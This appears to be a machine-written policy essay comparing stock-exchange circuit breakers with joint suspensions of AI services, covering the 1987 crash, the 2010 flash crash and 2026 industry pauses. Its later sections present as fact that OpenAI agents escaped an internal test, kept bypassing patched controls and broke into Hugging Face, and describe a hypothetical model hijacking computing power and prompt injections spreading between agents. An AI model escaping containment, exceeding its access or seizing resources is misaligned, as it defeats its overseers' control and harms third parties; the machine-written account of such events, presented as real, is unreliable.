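# Market-wide trading halts as a model for suspending AI services together

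## How trading halts and AI suspensions work

A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares on all of a country's exchanges at the same time, under a rule set beforehand. In the United States, a circuit breaker starts the halt automatically when a share index falls by a set amount in a day, such as 7%. The trigger is the value being measured, in this case the day's fall in the index, and the threshold is the level that starts the halt. All venues, meaning exchanges and other places where people trade shares, stop together, so none loses business to the others by stopping. "Circuit breaker" also names a software pattern for cutting off calls to a failing service and a training method that interrupts harmful output inside a model, but neither meaning applies here.

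AI providers, the companies that run AI models and sell access to them, have no such arrangement. Each can suspend its own service while its rivals carry on. In a joint halt, all the providers covered would suspend the same kind of AI service at the same time. Competing stock exchanges have almost forty years of practice in halting trading together, which is the reason to ask how much of that practice would carry over to AI.

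### The crash of October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The next largest one-day falls since the early 1920s were 12.8% and 11.7%, on the two worst days of the 1929 crash. President Reagan gave the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady, sixty days to find out what had happened. Its findings are usually called the Brady Report.

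Poor trade figures and a tax bill that threatened takeovers had started prices falling the week before. According to the Task Force, selling by a small number of institutions then turned the decline into a crash. Several of them used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more as prices fall to cap the owner's loss. Each drop in price therefore led to more selling, and other traders sold early to get ahead of it. On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion in futures, which are contracts on the later level of an index. Only about 3% of publicly traded shares changed hands during the decline, yet American stocks lost almost $1 trillion in value.

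Parts of the market did stop, though nobody had planned it. The New York Stock Exchange's (NYSE) automated order system, DOT, clogged. Exchanges halted individual shares, options and futures as they saw fit, communication lines jammed, and some of the dealers whose job was to keep quoting prices became hard to reach.

These scattered stops caused further damage. Arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between the price of futures and the price of the underlying shares, needed DOT to trade the shares. When it failed, they left the futures market, which lost buyers it badly needed. Futures fell below the value of the shares, and the gap then pulled share prices down further. DOT's failure also hindered programmed selling, so it might have seemed helpful to someone looking only at the stock exchange. The Task Force concluded that shares, futures and options were in effect one market, and that closing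 one part of it could destabilise the rest.

The Task Force therefore argued for halts that the markets design together and in advance, in preference to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". A pause would give firms time to settle their debts and check that everyone was solvent, and give buyers time to notice that prices had become attractive. The Task Force also expected halts to help on ordinary days. Large investors who know that trading will stop in a steep fall will find it harder to believe that they can sell enormous holdings in an afternoon, and may give up strategies that depend on doing so. The Task Force conceded that halts can trap investors who want to get out and can disrupt hedging, but it replied that a violent market will stop anyway, and that planning can only make the stop more orderly.

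Much of the case for trading halts rests on that reply, which doesn't transfer well to AI. A market can absorb only so much one-sided selling before it seizes up. A model that someone is using to break into computers has no such limit beyond its ordinary computing capacity. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance, and found no stop of any kind in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. The figure is rough and presumably includes cases in which there was nothing left to stop, but it suggests that a harmful AI service mostly keeps running until somebody acts. The Task Force's other point, that partial and uncoordinated stops can push trouble from one place to another, seems to transfer better.

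### The present American rule

The Brady panel recommended circuit breakers but didn't specify how they should work. By May 1988 a government working group had proposed a halt when the Dow fell 250 points, the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. The exchanges adopted their first common rules that year and rewrote them in 2012, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a committee of exchanges and trading firms.

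The current trigger is a fall in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, from the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out the three percentage thresholds in full. Traders can convert them into index levels before each session begins. During a sell-off late in 2026, the reporter Lanz gave 7,150.41 points as the level that would bring the first halt, in *S&P 500 Plunges, Wall Street Fears Circuit Breaker*. That implies a close of about 7,689 the day before, which is also the basis for the other levels in the last column of the table.

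| Level | Fall from previous close | What happens | S&P 500 level, after a close of 7,689 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes, if the fall comes between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. | about 7,150 |
| 2 | 13% | The same | about 6,689 |
| 3 | 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day, whatever the time | about 6,151 |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. If a 7% fall triggers Level 1 and prices keep falling after trading restarts, trading does not stop again until the index is 13% below the previous close. In the last 35 minutes of the session, only Level 3 can halt trading.

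The 15 minutes are a minimum because each share then goes through a reopening, an ordered procedure in which an auction sets a single starting price, and some auctions run late. The options markets stop as well, and NYSE cancels any options trade made after the trigger. A Level 1, 2 or 3 halt starts without any official having to judge whether the day counts as an emergency.

The rule stopped the whole market four times in March 2020, while it was still a pilot. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share trading, made NYSE's version permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), and it remains in force in late 2026. When Cboe EDGX (2026), another exchange, proposed to reorganise its rules on halts, it specified that the market-wide circuit breakers would be "retained without modification". In *Testing Opportunity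 for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026), NYSE Regulation called certain trading firms to an industry-wide rehearsal of Levels 1 and 2 on 11 April. Those firms had to attest afterwards that they could receive the halt and resume messages and send orders again, or that they had tried to. In July the exchange operator MIAX announced in *Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing and Member Designation Standards* (2026) that it would also take part in the year's test.

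South Korea's version uses mostly different numbers. Trading stops when the Kospi, the country's main share index, falls 8% and stays there for a minute. The halt lasts 20 minutes, during which traders may cancel orders but not place new ones, and a ten-minute auction follows. According to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi tracks U.S. stocks to tank nearly 9% after opening*, the rule was triggered on the Friday after the American midterm elections of November 2026, for the eleventh time that year. The S&P 500 had lost 4.36% the day before, well short of its own first threshold. Halts had become close to monthly in Seoul, though Americans treat them as a rare emergency measure.

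### Pauses in a single share

Most trading halts on American exchanges affect one company's shares and leave the rest of the market open. The mechanism, called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), was introduced after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* describes a moving price band that extends a set percentage above and below the share's reference price over the preceding five minutes. Trades may not take place outside the band. The percentage depends on the share's tier. One tier contains the companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000 (a broader index), along with selected exchange-traded products, and another contains nearly everything else.

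If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the company's main listing exchange must pause trading in that share. The pause is meant for real price moves, since the band already filters out stray orders.

A price band can also be used without an automatic pause. Some American exchanges are preparing to trade through the night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers and prices swing more. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves overnight bands of 20% for most shares, expected to start on 6 December 2026, with no automatic pause when a price reaches the edge. The main listing exchange may choose to halt the share, which then stays halted until the night session ends.

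The single-share pause is a joint stop, like the market-wide circuit breaker, because it binds every venue. Cboe EDGX classes both as regulatory halts, which apply wherever the share trades, and no venue may resume until the main listing exchange clears it. An exchange might also declare an operational halt because its own systems have broken down. This applies only on that exchange, and the others may keep trading.

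The designer of an AI scheme would therefore have to decide separately how much a halt stops and how many competitors it binds. Every provider might suspend one risky function and keep everything else running, much as all exchanges can pause trading in one share. A single provider shutting down completely is more like one exchange closing because of a computer failure.

### What an AI provider can suspend

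An AI service is access to a running model. People reach it through an app, through a programming interface that lets other companies' software send requests, or through an agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools such as a web browser. A provider can stop answering users entirely, or it can keep answering them but cut off its agents' tools, hold back a new model, or stop training the next one. Because these measures act on different things, one that suits one emergency may be useless in another.

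Perez describes in detail the clearest recent case of a provider suspending service, which began in June 2026. On 12 June the United States government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been publicly available for three days, and the government cited a demonstrated way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the demonstrated method.

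Cutting off tools is a narrower measure. The model can still explain how to write a program or book a flight, but it can't run the program or make the booking. This may be the most important kind of suspension when the danger comes from what agents do. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped onto the internet from an internal test with reduced safeguards, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Closing ChatGPT to the public would not have stopped the attack, because the agents came from an internal test.

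Tools are also harder for a provider to suspend than answers, because a customer may run the tools on its own machines, with its own passwords, and buy only the model's output. Perez argues more generally that control over an agent is divided among many actors, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

Delaying a release leaves existing services unchanged. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, and released it the following month. Halting training affects users even less directly, because it affects what future models can do and changes nothing for someone who is misusing a model today.

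The best-known calls in 2026 to slow AI down were about development. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies and coordinating checkpoints as capabilities grow, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Perez observes that such proposals leave open how anyone would stop a system already in operation. The trading halt is a model for that problem because it interrupts an activity already under way and then restarts it. This section therefore covers the suspension of running services and discusses releases and training only where they bear on it.

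Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June was a one-firm pause, since its rivals kept operating. Anthropic objected that other public models had comparable capability. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, anyone it turned away could have taken the same request to a competitor. The effect of a suspension depends on its coverage, the share of AI use that it reaches.

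Current law offers little basis for a joint halt. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, but this duty applies to individual systems. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress in July 2026, but Congress has not enacted any federal regime for stopping AI. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully explained how to coordinate an interruption or when operation may resume. A joint halt would need rules for both, and no law or agreement appears to provide for one yet.

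## Why a joint halt changes the cost of stopping

An AI provider that thinks its service has become dangerous can switch it off without asking anyone, but the financial cost usually deters it. The provider loses revenue during the stop and may permanently lose customers to rivals. A joint halt doesn't prevent the lost revenue, but it leaves customers with few rivals to switch to because most of them have stopped too.

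### Why a provider resembles an exchange

A trader who stops trading during a crash gives up some possible profits and avoids some possible losses. An exchange earns fees on other people's trades, so if it closes while its rivals stay open, traders send their orders to the rivals and the fees go with them. In AI, customers and any agents they run resemble traders, while providers resemble exchanges. Providers earn money from the requests customers send, and another provider's model could answer most of those requests.

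The comparison is looser when it comes to speed. A share is the same share on every exchange, so an order can move in milliseconds, and the next order can move back just as quickly. AI models differ from one another. A company that has built a product around one model may need days or weeks to test another, and once it has done that work it has less reason to return. Stopping alone should therefore cost an AI provider rather little in the first minutes and a good deal after a week or two, while an exchange starts losing orders at once. (Some customers already use software that forwards requests to a second provider when the first one fails. They can leave almost as fast as a trader.)

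### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On one afternoon in 2010, American markets had one halt that stopped everyone trading a product and another that applied to only one of many venues. Pengelly's *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash* describes the Dow falling 998.5 points at around 2:45 p.m. and rebounding almost as fast. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together and published preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September.

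One large seller sold about 35,000 E-minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500) between 2:32 and 2:45, according to the account of the final report in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Within four and a half minutes the E-mini fell 5%, and a large fund that tracks the same index fell 6%. Standing orders to buy the fund had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level.

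E-minis traded only on the electronic market of CME Group, the Chicago exchange company. CME Group testified that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of just 1,100 contracts. The drop triggered an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic, which paused trading for five seconds. Buyers were there when trading resumed, and the price then rose by more than 40 points.

CME had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but the timeline the SEC (2010) presented to a joint meeting with the CFTC also shows the rebound beginning with the pause. A single rebound can't prove that the pause caused it. Still, anyone who wanted to sell E-minis during the five-second pause had no other exchange to sell them on.

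However, many venues traded the same shares, and only NYSE had a brake of this kind. When a share's price moved too fast, NYSE slowed or paused trading in it so that more buyers and sellers could arrive. The price levels that triggered this, which NYSE called liquidity replenishment points, were reached more often between 2:00 and 2:30 that afternoon. The other venues kept trading, so a seller who didn't want to wait could go to one of them, perhaps one with fewer buyers. Some exchanges also declared "self-help", which allows a venue to bypass another that it thinks has stopped responding properly.

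According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, regulators' early hypothesis was that NYSE's brake had made matters worse. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had worsened the disruption. Regulators formed that view within two weeks of the event, and the brake may well have steadied prices on NYSE itself.

The share market remained unsettled after futures recovered. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, recounts that automated trading firms had paused their systems in response to the fall, and that market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, began to fear a wider problem. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that about 8,000 shares fell between 5% and 15%. The regulators concluded, among other lessons, that markets should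 harmonise the levels that trigger their circuit breakers. CME Group (2010) also wanted uniform rules, above all for the "highly fragmented" market in shares.

The single-share pauses that followed apply on every trading venue, but the futures and share markets took longer to align their limits. Before three of the four market-wide halts in March 2020, E-mini futures had already reached their overnight limit of 5%, while shares could fall 7% before trading stopped. CME raised its limit to 7% that October on the advice of an industry task force, the MWCB Working Group reported.

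The 2010 investigations were about prices, so they didn't measure how much business NYSE lost by slowing down. They do suggest a second reason, besides money, for AI providers to stop together. If only one provider restricts a dangerous function, requests for it will tend to move to the provider with the weakest safeguards.

### A worked example

A joint halt can reduce the money a provider loses by stopping. Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider earns 100 a day and is considering a 14-day stop. It will lose 1,400 in revenue whether or not others stop. If it stops alone, it will also lose customers worth 1,000 in future business, for a total of 2,400. If everyone stops, it will lose only the 1,400.

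Now suppose the provider expects carrying on to cost it 2,000 in lawsuits, repairs and lost trust. Stopping alone is too expensive at 2,400, but stopping with everyone else costs 1,400, which saves it 600.

Let *r* be daily revenue, *d* the length of the stop in days, *S* the value of the customers who leave if the firm stops alone, and *L* the loss the firm expects to avoid by stopping. The firm will stop alone if *L* is greater than *rd* + *S*, and it will stop with the others if *L* is greater than *rd*. A joint halt therefore changes its decision only when *L* lies between *rd* and *rd* + *S*, here between 1,400 and 2,400. A firm that expects to avoid a loss of 5,000 should stop at once without waiting for the others, while one that expects to avoid a loss of 500 won't want to stop even if the others do.

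A 15-minute halt, like the one on American exchanges, would cost a provider about 1 percent of a day's revenue, since there are 96 quarter-hours in a day. Stopping alone would add less than another 1 percent to the loss, even if customers left in proportion to the length of the stop.

| Length of stop | Lost revenue | Customers lost by stopping alone | Cost of stopping alone | Cost of stopping together |
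|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1,400 | 1,000 | 2,400 | 1,400 |
| 15 minutes | about 1 | less than 1 | less than 2 | about 1 |

A provider would accept either cost in the bottom row to avoid a loss of 2,000. Competition is therefore a poor reason to delay a stop this short, and the only reason to involve other providers would be that the danger also extends to their services. Exchanges, by contrast, need joint rules even for a 15-minute halt because their customers can move to another exchange in milliseconds.

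The example leaves out what a provider could gain by staying open while a rival stops. If the customers worth 1,000 move to the provider that stays open, its expected loss falls from 2,000 to 1,000. With two providers, the costs to each over 14 days are as follows.

| | The rival stops | The rival stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stops | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| The provider stays open | 1,000 | 2,000 |

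Each provider now loses less by staying open, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stay open and lose 2,000 each, when they would have lost 1,400 each had both stopped. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applies the term to AI. A promise to stop if the other does isn't enough, because each provider would lose less by breaking it. On these figures, a penalty of more than 400 for staying open during a halt would make stopping the cheaper choice in both columns. Exchanges don't face this choice during a market-wide halt, because the rule requires them to stop trading.

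The 2,000 also covers only the provider's own expected losses. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, much of the harm falls on people the provider will never compensate. A company, or a group of companies deciding together, will therefore stop less often than it should if it considers only its own costs. A joint halt removes the cost of customers leaving, but the companies' calculation still leaves out the harm they don't pay for.

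### Costs that a joint halt leaves uneven

Some providers can still suffer a competitive penalty from a joint halt, even if all of them obey it.

Fourteen days without AI revenue would hurt some companies far more than others. Google and Meta have other large businesses that can pay for their research, as TheWrap points out, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend mainly on income from their models. A smaller provider with enough cash for ten days might not survive the full halt, however serious it thought the danger was. Providers will also differ in the losses they expect to avoid by stopping, so they could reasonably disagree about whether to stop in the same emergency.

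Anyone outside the halt gains from it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was discussing how long a company can delay its next model. A company can probably suspend a running service for less time than that, because a customer who needs an answer today may be happy with a model that is a year behind.

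During a halt, an AI provider can use the chips that normally answer customers' requests to train new models or run experiments, whereas an exchange can't do much with its machines while trading is suspended. A 14-day halt would give the owner of a popular service two weeks of extra computing. Suppose this is worth 600 to one provider and nothing to another, whose chips are unsuitable. The halt then costs the first provider 800 and the second 1,400, and the first may reopen with better models on the way.

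Not all of the idle capacity would be useful. Training a large model from scratch takes many chips with fast connections between them, and providers spread much of their serving capacity over many sites. The idle capacity is better suited to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work is running the model. Agents that carry out AI research could also use chips that had been serving customers the day before.

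Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has described a similar arrangement. He expected research to continue at much the same speed but said companies could withhold new capabilities from public use, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That might be acceptable if the danger comes from people misusing a service, but if the models themselves are behaving dangerously, a halt that speeds up the training of their successors could leave everyone worse off.

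The designers of a joint halt could forbid providers from using idle chips for training, but someone would have to check that they complied. Traders can see within moments whether an exchange has stopped, but people outside a company can't see its training runs. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would have the same access as employees and might be able to tell what the chips are doing. A 15-minute halt avoids the problem because nobody could do much training in that time.

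### The one-firm pauses of 2026

AI companies can stop alone despite competition, as the training pauses of 2026 show. Axios reported in July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said an attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company.

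Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what people intend) and protect the model's files from theft. No incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if the work wasn't going well enough by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the competitors are. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives some support for this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

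The delay was not a full stop, however. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and made up for only some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some newer models until it could better detect misuse. Its existing products stayed on sale, and it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. Google was also releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and not very reliable source, counts four between mid-October and 18 November.

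Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and listed falling behind competitors as a risk to investors. A false statement in a prospectus would have legal consequences, so the author accepts that Anthropic delayed something, though how long the delay was remains uncertain.

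Anthropic's share price is very weak evidence of what the pause cost. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day of the announcement, but the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that same day, which obliges some funds to buy it, and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay.

A company can even gain from restraint if it sells itself as the careful one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take an interest in the practice. In the worked example, a reputation for care would lower *S*, the cost of customers leaving, and might occasionally turn it into a benefit. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that a company has to race to lead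 in this way, which encourages everyone else to race too.

These pauses suggest that companies can stop alone when the stop is fairly short, they choose its terms, and customers can keep using the products they already have. They are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if it had to turn those customers away. Anthropic did so in June, when it withdrew two models, but only after a government order.

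### Calls to slow down together

The companies and their staff say they need to act together. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and say that both companies and countries face it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

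The statement asks only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and its signatories disagree about whether to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Circuit breakers give some support to Sawyer's reason for signing, since the Brady panel also preferred planned stops to improvised ones.

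*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, sets out the most detailed plan. Companies would first admit the embedded evaluators. Those in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei claims that a coordinated slowdown could give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This resembles the argument for joint trading halts, except that he wants companies to keep training models, only more slowly.

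Altman, one of the rival chief executives who endorsed the plan that day, also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), and President Trump dismissed the concerns, saying that "whoever wins with AI wins". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, later disagreed too. As the second table showed, a single large company that does not join can remove much of the others' commercial protection.

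Competition with China is another limit on a joint halt. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei accepts that American companies can't slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones. China's state-run Global Times described his proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

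By the end of November the companies were asking for more, in proposals published within hours of each other (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Amodei wanted Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and to let the government stop a training run or a release. He argued that only a law could make every company comply. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and would raise those limits as companies proved their safeguards. Neither proposal calls for companies to suspend running services together.

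By then, the September endorsements had led to a voluntary accord at the White House but no new law, and Axios found no real enforcement. OpenAI had also asked lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law.

### The objection that a slowdown protects incumbents

Some critics think the companies want a joint slowdown because it would be good for business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for everyone to slow down, and was preparing to go public. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that a large company with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of risk assessments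 and audits, but a firm that makes many small custom models can't. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's later delay partly meets that challenge, as far as an unverified pause can.

UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the same outlet's article, reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply to the charge of capture. He says that capture usually happens over years and mostly in private, while the argument about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. He also argues that business loses influence over an issue as it becomes more important politically.

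This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic can write whatever law it likes. In October, a draft bill that the company was promoting in Congress became public, and one of its main lobbyists then promised to revise it. But publicity doesn't guarantee that a particular rule will be fair to small firms. Amodei says his rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, and he leaves regulators to decide where that is.

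The objection applies differently to a joint halt of running services. Audits cost money every year, while a halt costs most on the few days when it happens, although providers would also have to pay for rehearsals, as trading firms do. The greater threat to a small provider is running out of cash during a halt. Exempting small providers would spare them that risk and would probably bring them customers from the large ones, which incumbents would not want. It would also leave their models running, and Axios reports that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and modify.

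## Deciding which AI emergencies call for a joint halt

A joint halt is more disruptive than a one-firm pause because it also cuts off the customers of providers that may have done nothing wrong. The extra disruption is justified when stopping one provider would not stop the danger elsewhere. This can happen because other providers' systems share the fault, because the harm has already spread from one system to another, or because nobody knows whose system is responsible.

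An emergency calls for a joint halt only if the halt would reach whatever is causing the harm and narrower measures would be inadequate. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a company can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release: ban particular users, limit how many requests anyone sends, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. Several providers could take most of these steps together.

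### A fault in one model

If one provider's model behaves dangerously and other models don't, that provider should stop it alone. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user asks a newly released model to develop a universal antiviral drug. One copy of the model looks for more computing power and hijacks requests meant for other copies, so customers start receiving answers unrelated to their questions. Once customers have marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, the service automatically closes to everyone except a short list of essential users. Those users still get strange answers, so the head of the security team shuts the model down completely while the chief executive is asleep.

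No rival has to stop during this emergency. Afterwards, the company tells other developers what it found and presses for limits across the industry. Existing models trained with more than 70% of the computing used to train the faulty one should have no internet access until someone designs a test for the behaviour. The 70% figure is arbitrary, but the worry behind it is reasonable, since a danger found in one model may exist in others of similar size or design. If a test were already available, rivals could run it and restrict only the models that failed.

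Misuse is harder to confine than a model misbehaving on its own. Customers can avoid the danger from a misbehaving model by switching to another, but someone who is misusing a model can also switch and continue.

In June, Anthropic objected that rivals' public models had comparable capability. If that was true, it was a reason to stop more providers or none. According to Perez, the company also said that the demonstrated way around its safeguards was narrow and already known, which suggests that nobody needed to stop. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders can't easily judge either claim.

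### A flaw in shared software

Providers can also share a fault because they use the same software. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests used JFrog's Artifactory to supply software packages to test machines without giving them direct internet access. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes how agents took control of the company's copy of Artifactory in late June through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI took that copy offline on 5 July, blocked the vulnerable parts, told JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests the next day. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog later issued a release listing eight separate flaws credited to OpenAI.

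For most flaws, private disclosure is better than a joint halt. The finder privately tells the maker, who prepares a fix before attackers learn of the problem. If every provider suddenly shut down, attackers would know that the providers shared a weakness, perhaps before anyone had a fix. A joint halt becomes reasonable when attackers are already using the flaw, no fix or workaround exists, and providers can't disconnect the faulty component without shutting down the whole service.

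OpenAI's experience also shows the limits of fixing flaws one at a time. On 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents began reaching the internet through Artifactory again, and they later used a different flaw to get past the company's controls. Each fix closed one route, but the agents kept looking for others. OpenAI needed to stop the tests, which it could have done without any other company's help.

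### Agents that set one another off

The closest AI counterpart to the crash of October 1987 would be a group of agents, run by different firms, that react to one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, describes several ways this could go wrong. Agents that watch the same signals may all make the same decision at once. Together they may exhaust a shared resource. Malicious instructions can also spread between agents, because a text that one agent reads may tell it to send the same text to others. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant instructions in 72 hours, though these may not all have succeeded.

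One firm's restraint may achieve little in such a group. GovSim, a set of simulations, has language models share a limited resource such as a fishery or a pasture. In most rounds the models used it up quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues argue that a firm whose agents hold back will soon lose out to firms that don't restrain theirs. Stopping the agent that first passed on a malicious instruction also wouldn't remove the copies that other agents had received. Each firm may see only a small oddity in its own records, just as no single exchange could see the whole of the 1987 crash.

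This meets the test for a joint stop, but AI providers may not be the ones who need to stop. If the agents meet in a single marketplace, its operator can halt them all there, as an exchange halts its traders, while the underlying models keep serving everyone else. If the agents all run on one provider's model, that provider can stop them on its own. Reid and colleagues expect that firms' agents will often share a model, and a firm usually can't see which model another firm's agent uses.

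A joint halt by providers is necessary when agents built on several companies' models interact over the open internet, where no single operator can stop them all. The providers could begin by cutting off the agents' tools while still letting people ask questions.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face spent a week without knowing whose agents had attacked it. The agents were taking OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and looking for material that would help them solve the problems, and some inferred that Hugging Face might have it. They found Hugging Face users' access keys exposed on the internet and broke into the company's production systems on 11 July 2026. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face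 Incident in Plain English*.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the model behind the attack might have been a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, while an open-weight model has published files that anyone with suitable computers can run. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

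On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its test systems, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had stored. The two companies had been investigating the same attack. Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of those keys and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory during its own investigation.

If every AI provider had suspended its public services on 16 July, the halt would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which had removed the intruders three days earlier. It would also have missed the agents, because both of Hugging Face's guesses were wrong and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI was testing internally and didn't intend to release.

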